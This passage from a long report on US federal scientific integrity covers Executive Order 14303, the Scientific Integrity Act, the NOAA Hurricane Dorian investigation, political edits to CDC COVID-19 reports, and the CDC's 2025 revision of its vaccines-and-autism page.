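- free of conflicts of interest

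Few scientists would object to these aims, and some of the order's detailed rules are stricter than earlier ones. Agencies must publish the data and computer models behind influential findings. Staff now need the agency head's written approval to withhold such models under the freedom of information exemption for internal deliberations. Employees' statements about science must match the results of the analysis. The order's definition of "scientific information" includes facts and data "in any medium or form", which is arguably broad enough to cover a chatbot's answers about the climate. The rules apply to employees in every type of job, and agencies should hold contractors to them where practicable.

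The rule on uncertainty is harder to assess. It requires employees to communicate how uncertain a result is, which on a fair reading forbids exaggerating doubt as well as hiding it. But an official who added unwarranted "mays" and "likelys" to a report, as Cooney did, could cite the rule to defend those edits.

Until agencies wrote new policies, the order required them to follow the ones in force on January 19, 2021, the day before Biden took office, except where those conflicted with the order. The order describes this as restoring the policies of Trump's first administration, but many of them dated from the Obama years. So the order did not immediately abolish the older rules against suppressing findings. But agencies had to revoke designations and organisational changes made under Biden's memorandum, and the order put a different kind of official in charge of handling complaints.

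| | Biden's memorandum (2021) | Executive Order 14303 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees complaints | A senior career employee | A senior political appointee chosen by the agency head |
| Rule on political interference | Agencies must ban it | No explicit ban, but rules on misconduct, openness and accurate communication |
| Appeals | Agencies must publish an appeal process | Not mentioned |
| What agencies must publish | Yearly numbers of investigations and appeals | Data and models behind influential findings, but no complaint numbers |

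The appointee's process is the "sole and exclusive means" of dealing with alleged violations unless a law requires otherwise. That exception presumably preserves inspectors general and statutory whistleblower protections, but it leaves no separate role for a career integrity official whose position is based only on agency policy. The appointee may consult scientists when designing the process, but doesn't have to consult them about a particular case. If a scientist accused the head of an agency of suppressing a report, someone picked by the agency head would be in charge of the inquiry.

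An agency head can also ask the director of the White House budget office, in writing, to waive any of the order's requirements. The director can grant the waiver "for good cause" after consulting OSTP. The application must explain how the waiver fits the order's purposes, but the government does not have to publish it. For foreign affairs, military matters and national or homeland security, the agency head alone decides whether the order applies.

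### What agencies have done since

Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, sent agencies guidance on the nine tenets on June 23, 2025. The guidance emphasizes automation, public data repositories and standard data formats, according to MeriTalk's *OSTP Unveils Agency Data, AI Guidelines for Gold Standard Science*. Kratsios said the aim was to ensure "that science is no longer manipulated or misused to justify political ends". Agencies had to report publicly within 60 days (OSTP, 2025), which *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science* (Lupia, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) lists as August 22.

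The plans changed less than the order's language might suggest. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, met the deadline with *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), which largely presents the nine tenets as a continuation of the agency's existing work. AIP found that agency plans generally built on existing efforts. The new standards may therefore have made little practical difference to most researchers at first, while control over complaints changed more.

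Agencies made more significant changes in 2026. In June, Graham (2026) reported an official's statement that the administration's priorities influence research at the EPA.

The more direct change came by September, when NSF and the Commerce Department removed references to political interference from their policy documents, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *Science Agencies Pull 'Political Interference' Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies*. NSF's removed wording included the ban quoted earlier. Commerce oversees NOAA and the Census Bureau, and political officials had interfered with NOAA's forecasts and the Census Bureau's population counts in 2019 and 2020. The executive order still forbids falsifying a forecast. But a scientist whose agency head quietly withholds an accurate report now has a harder case to make, because no one has fabricated or misstated anything.

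### Should elected leaders direct government science?

Kratsios has defended the appointees' role as democratic. In a June 2025 op-ed quoted by AIP, he wrote that those appointed to represent the people have a responsibility to "help direct and coordinate the taxpayer-supported research enterprise in the national interest". Voters can remove a president whose priorities they dislike, but not a career official. The whale case also shows that someone outside the scientific staff may need to check their work, although in that case a court did so.

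The Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group that surveyed climate scientists in the Bush years, objects that the new system pays too little attention to political interference. Jules Barbati-Dajches, who works for the group, told AIP that agencies created integrity policies mainly to prevent inappropriate influence on science, especially political influence, and that "there was no emphasis of that in the OSTP guidance".

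The two arguments are partly about different things. Kratsios makes a good case for letting elected leaders decide how much to spend on climate research or which diseases to study first, but his argument is much less convincing when applied to complaints about facts. An election gives a president the authority to reject a carbon tax, but it can't settle whether a press officer misreported the size of the ozone hole. The order doesn't separate these two kinds of decision, so an appointee can help set the agency's priorities and also decide whether a colleague distorted a finding to suit them.

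Biden's system did not fully solve this problem either. The 2022 task force warned that career integrity officials might hesitate to investigate their own bosses. But a career official's job depends less on the president's favour than a political appointee's does. Under the 2025 order, the investigator and the accused may both owe their positions to the same president, so the arrangement is weakest in the cases that led Obama to write his memorandum.

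### The Scientific Integrity Act

A president can revoke an earlier president's memorandum or executive order without a vote in Congress. Trump revoked Biden's memorandum this way, and a future president could do the same to Executive Order 14303. Neither that order nor Obama's memorandum gives anyone a right to enforce it in court. Biden also told agencies to check material they had issued since January 20, 2017, when Trump first took office, and Trump later told them to review actions from Biden's term. The budget office's memorandum on "truth-seeking" and neutral AI models is a similar directive, so any protection for accuracy that depends on it may last only until the next administration.

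The Scientific Integrity Act would put the main protections into law. According to The Lobby News' *Scientific Integrity Act*, a summary of the House bill, each agency that funds, conducts or oversees research would have to adopt and enforce a scientific integrity policy. The policy would have to bar anyone from suppressing or altering findings, ensure that scientific conclusions are not based on political considerations, and let researchers share their results. PolicyRisk's *Scientific Integrity Act* adds that agencies would have 90 days to appoint a career integrity officer and 180 days to set up a process for disputes and appeals.

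A law would be much harder to reverse than an order, but the integrity officer would still work inside the agency and might still have to investigate its leaders. The bill is also narrower than Biden's memorandum, which required an integrity official at every agency. The bill might not cover an agency that ran a public chatbot but had no part in scientific research.

Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, introduced the current House version, H.R. 1106, on February 6, 2025. The U.S. Congress' *Scientific Integrity Act* (2025) lists Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican who sponsored the bill in the previous Congress, among its original supporters. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the Senate version, S. 4545, on May 14, 2026. The bill had not been before the Senate for seven years, according to Reed's *The Scientific Integrity Act Just Got Its Biggest Boost in Seven Years* (2026).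 All 20 of Schatz's cosponsors are Democrats, according to AIP's *Scientific Integrity Act of 2026*, and the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass the legislation before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

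## What happened when the Hurricane Dorian forecast tested an integrity policy?

When Hurricane Dorian approached the United States in late August 2019, NOAA already had a scientific integrity policy that covered political appointees and gave scientists the right to correct official documents about their work. Even so, NOAA publicly criticised its own forecasters less than 20 hours after the White House asked for a correction or explanation. The agency then took about nine months to rule that this had violated the policy.

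### September 1 to 6, 2019

On Sunday, September 1, at 10:51 a.m. Eastern time, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that "will most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". Twenty minutes later, the National Weather Service office in Birmingham tweeted that "Alabama will NOT see any impacts from #Dorian". The office was probably responding to worried residents rather than to the president. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) reports that residents had been phoning the office, four of them before the president tweeted. The forecasters testified that they hadn't seen his message, and investigators found no evidence that they had.

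The National Hurricane Center's map that morning gave a small part of Alabama a 5 to 10 percent chance of tropical-storm-force winds, which start at about 39 miles per hour. No advisory from August 28 to September 2 put the chance above 30 percent. The Birmingham office typically issues a watch at 30 to 40 percent and a warning at 50 to 60 percent. Neil Jacobs, an atmospheric scientist and then NOAA's acting administrator, later texted Commerce Department officials that 39-mile-per-hour winds would mean "just a windy day even if it was 100% chance". The forecasters' "any" was therefore slightly too strong, though much closer to the forecast than the president's "most likely".

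On September 4, Trump displayed a NOAA map on which the storm's probable path had been extended with a marker to include Alabama. Anchorage Daily News' *NOAA leaders violated agency's scientific integrity policy, Sharpiegate investigation finds* (2020) states that Trump modified the map, while the inspector general's office says only that he displayed it.

The following evening Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, whose department includes NOAA. Mulvaney wrote that the weather service appeared to have "intentionally contradicted the president" and added, "He wants either a correction or an explanation or both." Ross had already suggested that the forecasters were answering questions from Alabama. Mulvaney replied that in that case they should have described the risk as slight, or as over.

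NOAA issued an unsigned statement on the afternoon of September 6, hours after Dorian made landfall in North Carolina. The agency said its forecasts had shown that tropical-storm-force winds "could impact Alabama", and that the Birmingham office had used "absolute terms" that did not match the probabilities in the best forecasts then available. Both points were technically correct, but NOAA compared only the forecasters' words with the probabilities and did not mention the president's much larger error. NASA's press office had similarly misled readers about the ozone hole without publishing a false sentence.

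### Why NOAA brought in outsiders

NOAA's scientific integrity officer, Cynthia Decker, received four complaints between September 9 and 11. Thomas and Schwarber (2020), in *NOAA Leaders Clash Over Hurricane Dorian Scandal*, name the people who filed them:

- Craig McLean, NOAA's acting chief scientist
- Carl Childs, a scientist in NOAA's emergency response division
- Jane Lubchenco, a former NOAA administrator
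- Paul Tonko, the congressman who sponsors the Scientific Integrity Act

Decker found that the complaints, which concerned the head of her own agency, warranted an inquiry. She recommended an outside investigation because the accused held such senior positions, according to McLean's (2021) *FY 2020 Scientific and Research Misconduct Annual Report*. NOAA hired the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonpartisan nonprofit that conducts assessments for government agencies.

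The National Academy of Public Administration's *Independent Assessment of Allegations of Scientific Misconduct* gives the standard of proof as a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a violation had to be more likely than not. The panel also had to decide whether any violation was intentional, knowing or reckless. It examined three allegations, two of which concerned Jacobs and Julie Kay Roberts, a political appointee who was NOAA's communications director and deputy chief of staff.

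| Allegation | Provisions of NOAA's policy | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| NOAA's media guidance limited scientists' contact with the press and public | Sections 4.05, 4.06 and 5.02 | No violation |
| The Birmingham forecasters had no chance to review the statement | Section 7.01, part of the code of ethics for managing science | Jacobs and Roberts violated it |
| Political pressure drove the statement, which wrongly criticised the forecasters and damaged NOAA's reputation for independence | Section 7.02, part of the same code | Jacobs and Roberts violated it |

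On June 15, 2020, Stephen Volz, the career official who ran NOAA's satellite service, accepted all three findings in his *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct* (Volz, 2020).

The finding on media guidance is the most doubtful. The panel considered it reasonable to coordinate messages during an emergency, and Volz noted that NOAA routinely did so. Lubchenco, Spinrad and Rosenberg (2020), who had together filed one of the complaints, replied that the policy lets scientists speak to the media on scientific matters without approval. The guidance also frustrated the forecasters, because they couldn't explain publicly that they hadn't been answering the president. NOAA's leaders knew by September 2 that the forecasters hadn't been answering him, but didn't say so publicly.

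### Jacobs's defence

Jacobs denied misconduct in a written reply, *Review of NAPA's Findings Regarding Scientific Integrity*. He argued that the policy was meant for research and did not cover the tweet or the statement. This is the weakest part of his defence, because the clause he quotes lets scientists correct "any official document (such as a press release or report)" that refers to their work. Volz took the policy to cover everything that NOAA staff communicate as part of their mission, from journal articles to tweets. His reading might extend to an agency chatbot's answers about the weather, but this is debatable because he was writing about communications "issued by NOAA personnel".

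Jacobs had a better argument about intent. The policy defines this kind of misconduct as "intentional circumvention" of the scientific process, but the panel used the accompanying handbook's lower standard, which includes reckless disregard. Volz did not address the discrepancy. He accepted that Jacobs and Roberts had twice recommended removing the reference to Birmingham, but still held them responsible because they then released the statement as NOAA's own.

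Jacobs also called the panel's view of the right of review unworkable, writing that it would have required Birmingham to get the National Hurricane Center's permission to tweet about the center's forecast. This is a fair objection to a rule covering every passing mention of a colleague's work, but it hardly excuses criticising a named office without consulting it. A NOAA press officer contacted the Birmingham office on the morning of September 6, but only to check when it had posted its messages.

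Jacobs's last argument was that nobody had suppressed a finding. The panel agreed that there was "no direct suppression or alteration of scientific findings", but worried that the statement would discourage scientists from speaking freely. Jacobs dismissed this as speculation about the future. The inspector general's interviews give the panel's concern some support, since one Birmingham forecaster was so upset that they briefly asked to be reassigned.

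### Pressure from the Commerce Department

NOAA's policy applied only to NOAA personnel, so the panel had no access to Commerce Department staff. Lubchenco and colleagues complained that the panel also lacked text messages and unredacted emails, and could not establish why NOAA had issued the statement. McLean writes that several of the department's political employees "could likely be found to have violated" the policy, but that NOAA had no power to pursue them.

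The department's inspector general, Peggy Gustafson, could question them. Her office interviewed 26 people, including Ross. It found that Ross's chief of staff, Michael Walsh, ran the response while travelling with Ross in Europe. It also found that a department lawyer, David Dewhirst, typed the statement in Washington. Jacobs, Roberts and two NOAA press officers said they had objected to naming Birmingham. Roberts recalled someone, probably Dewhirst, telling her that without the line about Birmingham the statement "wouldn't meet the need". Ross, Walsh and Dewhirst did not recall any objection.

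Roberts testified that Walsh phoned her at about 2:30 a.m. on September 6 and told her jobs were on the line, which Walsh denied. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found no credible evidence that anyone had directly threatened to fire Jacobs or other staff, but thought it reasonable for Jacobs to infer that his job depended on complying. Jacobs said he had considered resigning or refusing, but decided that a milder statement was the least bad option.

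Some of these disputes cannot be settled because the records no longer exist. Jacobs remembered the first draft as "just ripping" Birmingham, while Dewhirst, who had saved only the final wording, said the versions were not substantially different. Roberts had deleted relevant text messages from her government phone, and investigators found her explanation unconvincing. Investigators would have the same difficulty if officials changed a chatbot's instructions without keeping earlier versions.

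Department officials said they had wanted to correct an inaccurate tweet. Gustafson's office found this "not credible", partly because the tweet was five days old and nobody had corrected Birmingham's many similar posts. It concluded that the department had required NOAA to issue a statement that did not serve NOAA's interests, but it expressly did not judge whether anyone had violated the scientific integrity policy. The panel that did apply the policy, unlike Gustafson's office, could not question Commerce officials.

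Government Executive's *IG* (2020) reports that on July 1, 2020, Gustafson accused the department of obstructing the release of her full report, which the department denied. The House science committee had also requested interviews with Commerce staff, and was still waiting for them after the panel's report came out, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Expresses Concern Over Assessment into Alleged Violation of Scientific Integrity*.

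### Ten recommendations and no penalties

Volz adopted ten recommendations. NOAA and Commerce were to sign an agreement that gave NOAA control over the scientific content of severe weather messages and limited Commerce to policy content. Political officials were to be trained in scientific integrity, and NOAA was to agree with the inspector general on how to investigate senior leaders in future. Volz also urged Commerce to adopt a policy covering its own leadership. Commerce has since removed references to political interference from its policy documents.

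None of the recommendations penalised anyone. Lubchenco and colleagues called for disciplinary action, and McLean was disappointed that there was none. He did not accept the pressure on Jacobs as an excuse, writing that integrity includes "knowing when to say no, and be prepared to walk away". But punishing only Jacobs and Roberts would have penalised two people who had objected and not the officials who overruled them. Still, without any penalty, an appointee under similar pressure would have little reason to refuse.

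The forecasters got help from their managers sooner than they did through the policy. On September 7, the leaders of the National Weather Service sent all staff a message defending the integrity of the forecasts, without asking NOAA or the department for approval. Two days later, the service's director publicly praised the Birmingham office at a conference in Alabama, where the forecasters received a standing ovation. The panel did not finish its report until March 2020.

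The findings did not end either appointee's career. Roberts moved to another part of the Commerce Department in December 2019, before the panel reported. In January 2020, during the investigation, Trump nominated Jacobs to lead NOAA permanently, and he chose him again in 2025. Jacobs started work that October, according to *Neil Jacobs takes the helm at NOAA for second time* (Cusick, 2025). He was still administrator a year later, when two members of Congress wrote to him about cuts to weather satellites, according to *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting* (Yuval Rosenberg, 2026).

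On July 25, 2025, less than a week before a Senate committee was due to take up Jacobs's nomination, NOAA placed Volz, who had ruled against Jacobs, on leave along with Jeff Dillen, its deputy general counsel. Johansen and Cusick (2025), in *NOAA places 2 veteran officials on leave*, quote a NOAA spokeswoman who attributed Dillen's leave to "performance issues" and Volz's to "an unrelated matter". Three days later, Volz said he had "no idea" what the investigation into him covered, according to Cusick (2025), in *NOAA satellite chief still doesn't know why he's on leave*. He was still on leave in June 2026, according to Mongabay's *Fisheries and climate research would be hit hard in Trump's proposed budget* (2026).

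The timing led Democrats on the House science committee to suspect a purge, but it doesn't prove retaliation. Volz also ran the satellite program that the administration was cutting, so it may have had other reasons. Even without proof, career officials who have to rule on a complaint against an appointee may see his case as a warning.

### Did scientists trust the complaint process?

Even before Dorian, many federal scientists approved of the policies but were reluctant to use them. In early 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists and Iowa State University sent a survey to more than 63,000 federal scientists at 16 agencies. *Science Under Trump*, the Union's report on the results, found that 64 percent of respondents agreed that their agency followed its integrity policy, but only 42 percent would be willing to report a violation and trusted that they would be treated fairly. NOAA was among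 the agencies that did relatively well overall, but the survey predates Dorian and so cannot show how the case affected NOAA's staff.

The EPA's inspector general also surveyed staff in 2018. Almost 400 respondents involved in science had experienced possible violations without reporting them, according to The Hill's *EPA employees allege leadership interference with science in watchdog survey*. Of these, 251 said the concern involved interference by a manager or senior leader. So a count of formal complaints would probably miss many cases that integrity policies are meant to catch.

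The EPA surveyed its staff again in 2021, asking mainly about 2019 and 2020. Of the 2,668 people who answered a question about unreported allegations, nearly one in six had one, as Lee (2021), in *Some EPA Science Integrity Lapses Unreported, Survey Says*, reported. PEER (2021), a group that supports government whistleblowers, drew attention to the 209 respondents, or 7.9 percent, who had at some time experienced retaliation over a scientific integrity issue. Detailed results from EPA (2023) show how people who had raised an allegation rated the help they received:

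| Whom they contacted | Number who gave a rating | Found the contact helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific integrity official or program | 51 | 51% |
| Inspector general | 34 | 56% |
| Union | 27 | 59% |
| First-line supervisor | 79 | 42% |
| Second-line supervisor | 61 | 34% |

These groups are small, so many of the differences could be due to chance. A rating may also depend more on whether someone won the case than on how well the official handled it. But only about half of those who went to the integrity program found it helpful. More people had taken their allegation to a supervisor, and many of the unreported concerns were about people in such positions.

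Scientific integrity and morale apparently improved under President Biden. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) found both to be better than under previous administrations, and credited stronger policies. The group campaigns for such policies, and a change of president could have improved morale without them. Its survey also predates the 2025 executive order that put political appointees in charge of complaints, so it is weak evidence of whether scientists trust the process now.

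## How have officials interfered with federal health reports?

While NOAA was still deciding the Dorian complaints, political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) were trying to change what the CDC published about COVID-19. They mainly targeted the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, the CDC's flagship publication, which carries short studies of outbreaks and other health threats.

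The fullest account comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which had a Democratic majority. Its 2022 report draws on more than 200,000 pages of documents and interviews with 19 senior officials. Republican staff objected in *Select Subcommittee Republicans’ Findings and Democrats’ Failures* (2022) that Democrats had used the panel "as a hatchet against political adversaries". The panel's language is partisan. An earlier document, *The Trump Administration’s Pattern of Political Interference in the Nation’s Coronavirus Response* (2021), refers to a list of 61 instances of interference that seems to mix pressure on scientists with policy decisions the Democrats opposed. But the appointees themselves wrote the emails in the 2022 report, and one of its main witnesses is Robert Redfield, whom Trump chose to run the CDC.

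### The weekly report

Before the pandemic, officials outside the CDC did not help edit the weekly report or see drafts. Anne Schuchat, then the CDC's principal deputy director, called this "a firewall between the editorial production and political levels". A firewall in this sense is a rule that bars certain officials from directing or altering certain kinds of content. This one was based on long-standing practice, and it broke down in May 2020.

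That month, officials took offence at an article by Schuchat about the government's early response to the virus. Kyle McGowan and Amanda Campbell, then the CDC's chief of staff and deputy chief of staff, said the administration had wanted the article to conclude that the government had done everything it could. They recalled HHS Secretary Alex Azar warning that his department would take over approval of the weekly report if the CDC did not "get in line". The CDC then began sending summaries of forthcoming articles to political appointees, including Michael Caputo, a Trump ally who ran the HHS public affairs office, and his senior adviser Paul Alexander.

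The subcommittee found that HHS officials tried to alter, delay or rebut at least 19 CDC reports in 2020, and managed to alter or delay at least five. Some attempts achieved much more than others:

| CDC report | What officials wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to doctors about a dangerous inflammatory syndrome in children | A pause for review, and a weaker link to the coronavirus | The CDC released it a day later |
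| Early spread of the virus in the United States | A new title, and praise for the administration | The CDC changed the title but left out the praise |
| Rise in prescriptions of hydroxychloroquine, an unproven treatment | To shelve the article | It appeared more than nine weeks late |
| Outbreak at a Georgia summer camp | Changes to the text | Editors cut the only mention of schools, and it appeared two days late |
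| All future articles | A halt unless Alexander had read and approved them | The CDC kept publishing |
| Who should get the first vaccines | Azar twice asked Redfield to reject the advice | The CDC published it |

The new title of the article on early spread began "Evidence of Limited Early Spread". Alexander had written that he wanted the edit because he worried that, if the CDC traced cases to Europe, reporters would ask why the president had not stopped travel from there sooner. Redfield, the CDC's director, replied, "I agree with Paul."

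The delays are harder to interpret. The summer camp article came out about 15 minutes after Redfield finished testifying to the subcommittee, so members could not ask him about it. Redfield said he did not remember the reason for the delay and doubted that it was related to his testimony. The hydroxychloroquine article reported that prescriptions had risen 80-fold in a year, although there was no good evidence that the drug worked against COVID-19. Alexander had asked colleagues, "is this not the article we were shelving?", so his office probably contributed to the delay.

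### What made resistance possible

On August 8, 2020, Alexander emailed Redfield and others to demand "an immediate stop" to the weekly report. He wrote that nothing was to go out unless he had read it, agreed with the findings and adjusted the text. Christine Casey, one of the editors, was so alarmed that she woke a senior manager, Michael Iademarco, at about 2 a.m. She testified that Iademarco later told her to do nothing and to delete the email, and that she understood the instruction came from Redfield. Iademarco and Redfield both denied giving the instruction. Casey printed a copy of the email before deleting it.

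The editors could refuse partly because they had a clear rule to defend. One CDC official called Alexander's demand "a red line", and Casey described it as a breach of the firewall, so nobody had to judge whether this particular edit went too far. The rule also limited the appointees' official access to summaries, even after May. They obtained at least two full drafts because Nina Witkofsky, a CDC official, broke the practice and passed them on. The editor-in-chief, Charlotte Kent, reportedly told colleagues that she had threatened to resign publicly. Redfield said he told staff to ignore Alexander's emails, though he had accepted some of the earlier changes.

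Months of objections inside the CDC did not stop the pressure. On September 9 a Politico reporter asked HHS about Alexander. Two days later Witkofsky had him removed from the mailing list, and within a week of the reporter's question Alexander had left the department.

CDC officials told the subcommittee that the weekly report had kept its scientific integrity. That seems broadly right, since the successful changes described above affected titles, emphasis and timing, not the data. But many people read only the title, and a nine-week delay can matter a great deal when doctors are already prescribing the drug.

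### Guidance and briefings

The firewall did not cover the CDC's guidance, which tells the public and institutions how to protect themselves. Redfield said the CDC usually could not issue guidance until the White House budget office approved it. Russell Vought directed that office and later signed the 2025 memorandum on unbiased AI models.

In May 2020 the CDC posted advice for churches and other faith communities. The next evening, Redfield and the White House had CDC official Jay Butler and his team replace it with a version the White House had approved. Redfield said the CDC had posted the wrong version by mistake. Butler compared the two and found the White House had removed references to face coverings, suggestions for online services and advice to consider limiting choirs. He told his team the new version was "not good public health", and later testified that agreeing to post it "will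 haunt me for some time".

In August 2020 the CDC stopped recommending tests for everyone who had been in close contact with an infected person. Several officials said Scott Atlas, an adviser to Trump, had led the change. Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, had summarised his view in her own words in an email two weeks earlier: "Case identification is bad for the President's reelection". But Brett Giroir, who oversaw testing, said the White House task force had approved a draft of the guidance. Birx blamed the new guidance for a sharp fall in testing, but the timing alone cannot prove that. After strong criticism from public health experts, the CDC reversed the change on September 18.

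Edits to guidance are not always political interference. Elected officials have a legitimate role in deciding what to advise churches, because that advice weighs infection risk against religious practice. They could have announced a more permissive policy themselves and left the CDC's advice in place. Instead, they published their choice under the CDC's name, so readers would have taken it for the scientists' judgement.

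The White House also kept CDC scientists from speaking. On February 25, 2020, Nancy Messonnier, who led the CDC's work on respiratory diseases, warned reporters that the coronavirus would spread in the United States and might severely disrupt daily life. Her warning angered Trump, and the next day the vice president's office took over approval of coronavirus communications. For about three months afterward, the CDC held no telephone briefings for reporters. "We weren't told yes, so we couldn't move forward", one CDC communications official explained. When an agency treats silence as a refusal, officials can suppress information without creating a record of the decision.

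### Why nobody filed a complaint

In April 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Scientific Integrity*, a review of four parts of HHS: the CDC, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the office that prepares for public health emergencies. The auditors read the agencies' policies, interviewed 16 employees and ran a confidential hotline for two months.

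The auditors deliberately looked for people in units that had worked on COVID-19, some of which had already been the subject of allegations, so their results cannot show how common interference was. They also did not verify what employees told them. At the department's request, an agency liaison attended each interview unless the employee objected, which could have made some people less frank.

None of the four agencies had defined political interference or explained how to report it. None could identify any formal internal complaint about it from 2010 through 2021, a period that includes Caputo's and Alexander's actions. Yet employees at the CDC, FDA and NIH told the auditors that they had seen what they considered interference, and a few at the CDC and FDA believed it had led officials to alter or suppress findings. They said they hadn't reported it mainly because they feared retaliation,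 did not know how to report it, or assumed that their leaders already knew. At the CDC that last assumption was reasonable, because Alexander had sent some of his demands directly to the director.

A few people complained to outside bodies instead, including Rick Bright, a senior official who filed a whistleblower complaint in May 2020. The HHS inspector general's staff could recall fewer than ten allegations of this kind over about 30 years, apart from seven recent requests from Congress. Concern about interference came from both parties. In July 2021, Republicans in Congress accused the CDC of changing its mask advice for political reasons under President Biden. The GAO did not rule on any of the allegations.

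HHS accepted all seven of the GAO's recommendations, and the GAO lists three as implemented. The FDA, the CDC and HHS rewrote their policies in 2023 and 2024 to define political interference and explain how to report it. NIH did the same, but the GAO's recommendation to NIH also covered training, which is incomplete at all four agencies the GAO reviewed. HHS launched an optional online course in January 2025. By March, 433 employees of the four agencies had taken it, including 131 at the CDC and seven at the emergency preparedness office.

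Even the completed reforms may not have lasted, because the May 2025 order on gold standard science temporarily restored the policies in effect in January 2021. The GAO had found that the CDC, FDA and HHS policies from that time did not define political interference.

### False citations and a dismissed director

Health officials in Trump's second term have relied less on editing scientists' reports and more on publishing their own. On May 22, 2025, the day before Trump signed the gold standard order, a commission led by HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. released *Make America Healthy Again*, a report on chronic disease in children. A week later, the news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of the report's cited sources did not exist. One was attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written it. Some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's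 software adds to citations, which suggests that someone used a chatbot to compile the references.

The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues". HHS corrected the references and said that the substance of the report had not changed. Careless use of AI explains the false citations at least as well as intent to deceive does, and nobody had altered a scientist's finding, so this probably was not political interference as defined for agency science. Still, if the conclusions could stay the same after some of their sources were found not to exist, they cannot have depended much on those sources.

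On August 27, 2025, the White House fired CDC director Susan Monarez less than a month after she took office. A spokesman said she was "not aligned with the President's agenda". In September, Monarez told the Senate health committee that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had demanded that she approve the recommendations of the CDC's vaccine advisers in advance and fire career officials without cause. Kennedy denied telling her to approve the recommendations, and said he asked her to resign after she told him she was not trustworthy. Several senior scientists resigned in protest, including Daniel Jernigan, who had led the CDC's coronavirus response in early 2020.

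A president may replace a director over policy. But if Monarez's account is right, Kennedy wanted her to agree to accept scientific advice before anyone had given it, which would have made her review pointless.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Less than three months later, HHS reversed the CDC's public position on vaccines and autism. The agency's web page had cited a 2013 CDC study and stated that there was "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). The new text, posted on November 19, 2025 and quoted by Good Morning America, described "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not excluded a link with the vaccines given to infants. The page also included the accusation that health authorities had ignored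 studies that supported a link.

In CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, CDC officials said that political appointees at HHS had devised the change. The appointees then told an employee in the acting CDC director's office to make it, without consulting the two CDC centers whose experts had reviewed earlier changes. Kennedy told the *New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change.

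Andrew Nixon, the department's communications director, called the new text a "common-sense update" in line with "gold standard science". He argued that studies had "not definitively ruled out potential associations" and that health agencies had dismissed research on possible biological mechanisms. The department is right on a narrow point. Much of the research concerns the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and scientists have studied some other infant vaccines less.

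The evidence against a link is nevertheless very strong. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, cited more than 40 high-quality studies in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people. Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation explained that no study can prove that one thing never causes another. The new wording therefore sets a standard that no evidence could meet. That conflicts with the gold standard order, which requires hypotheses that evidence could prove false.

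Most of Philip Cooney's edits to climate reports weakened the scientists' main conclusion without removing it. The CDC, by contrast, said on its new page that scientists' conclusion that vaccines do not cause autism had no basis in evidence. Some autism researchers expected more unreliable statements from the agency, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*.

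The old, accurate heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. A note explained that HHS had kept it because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor who had backed Kennedy's confirmation. After the administration changed the page again in July 2026, Cassidy said he would support Trump's new nominee for CDC director, Erica Schwartz, as Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*. The revised page still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based.

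In 2020 Alexander had to argue with editors who controlled the text, and his emails left investigators a record of what he wanted. In 2025 appointees could bypass the scientists. Experts had no draft to defend, and the firewall around the weekly report did not cover the website, where the change was made. A web page also usually has no named authors to object that it misrepresents their work. It states the position of the whole agency, and AI models can learn from it or retrieve it.

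This method is harder for staff to resist, but the public can detect it more easily because anyone can compare the new page with an archived copy. Kennedy also openly took responsibility. Caputo and Alexander, by contrast, worked through private emails, many of which became public only because Congress obtained them.

### Vaccine advice in 2026

Kennedy had also replaced all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in June 2025. That December, Trump told HHS to compare US childhood vaccine recommendations with those of similar countries. The department's study, published in January 2026, found that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any of those countries, and the CDC shortened its schedule. In March a court suspended the new schedule and the committee appointments, according to Groom in Brief's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*.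 AP's *Trump tells agencies to align with study* reported that Trump later endorsed the study and told agencies to align with it.

On August 10 he went further with an executive order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). It recommends that all children receive vaccines against 11 diseases, down from 18 under earlier CDC advice, and gives HHS 90 days to propose related policies. The White House's fact sheet on the order (2026) cites parental choice, scientific evidence and the practice of other developed countries as reasons. Trust for America's Health, a public health group, objected in its *Statement in Response to Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) that the order bypassed independent expert review.

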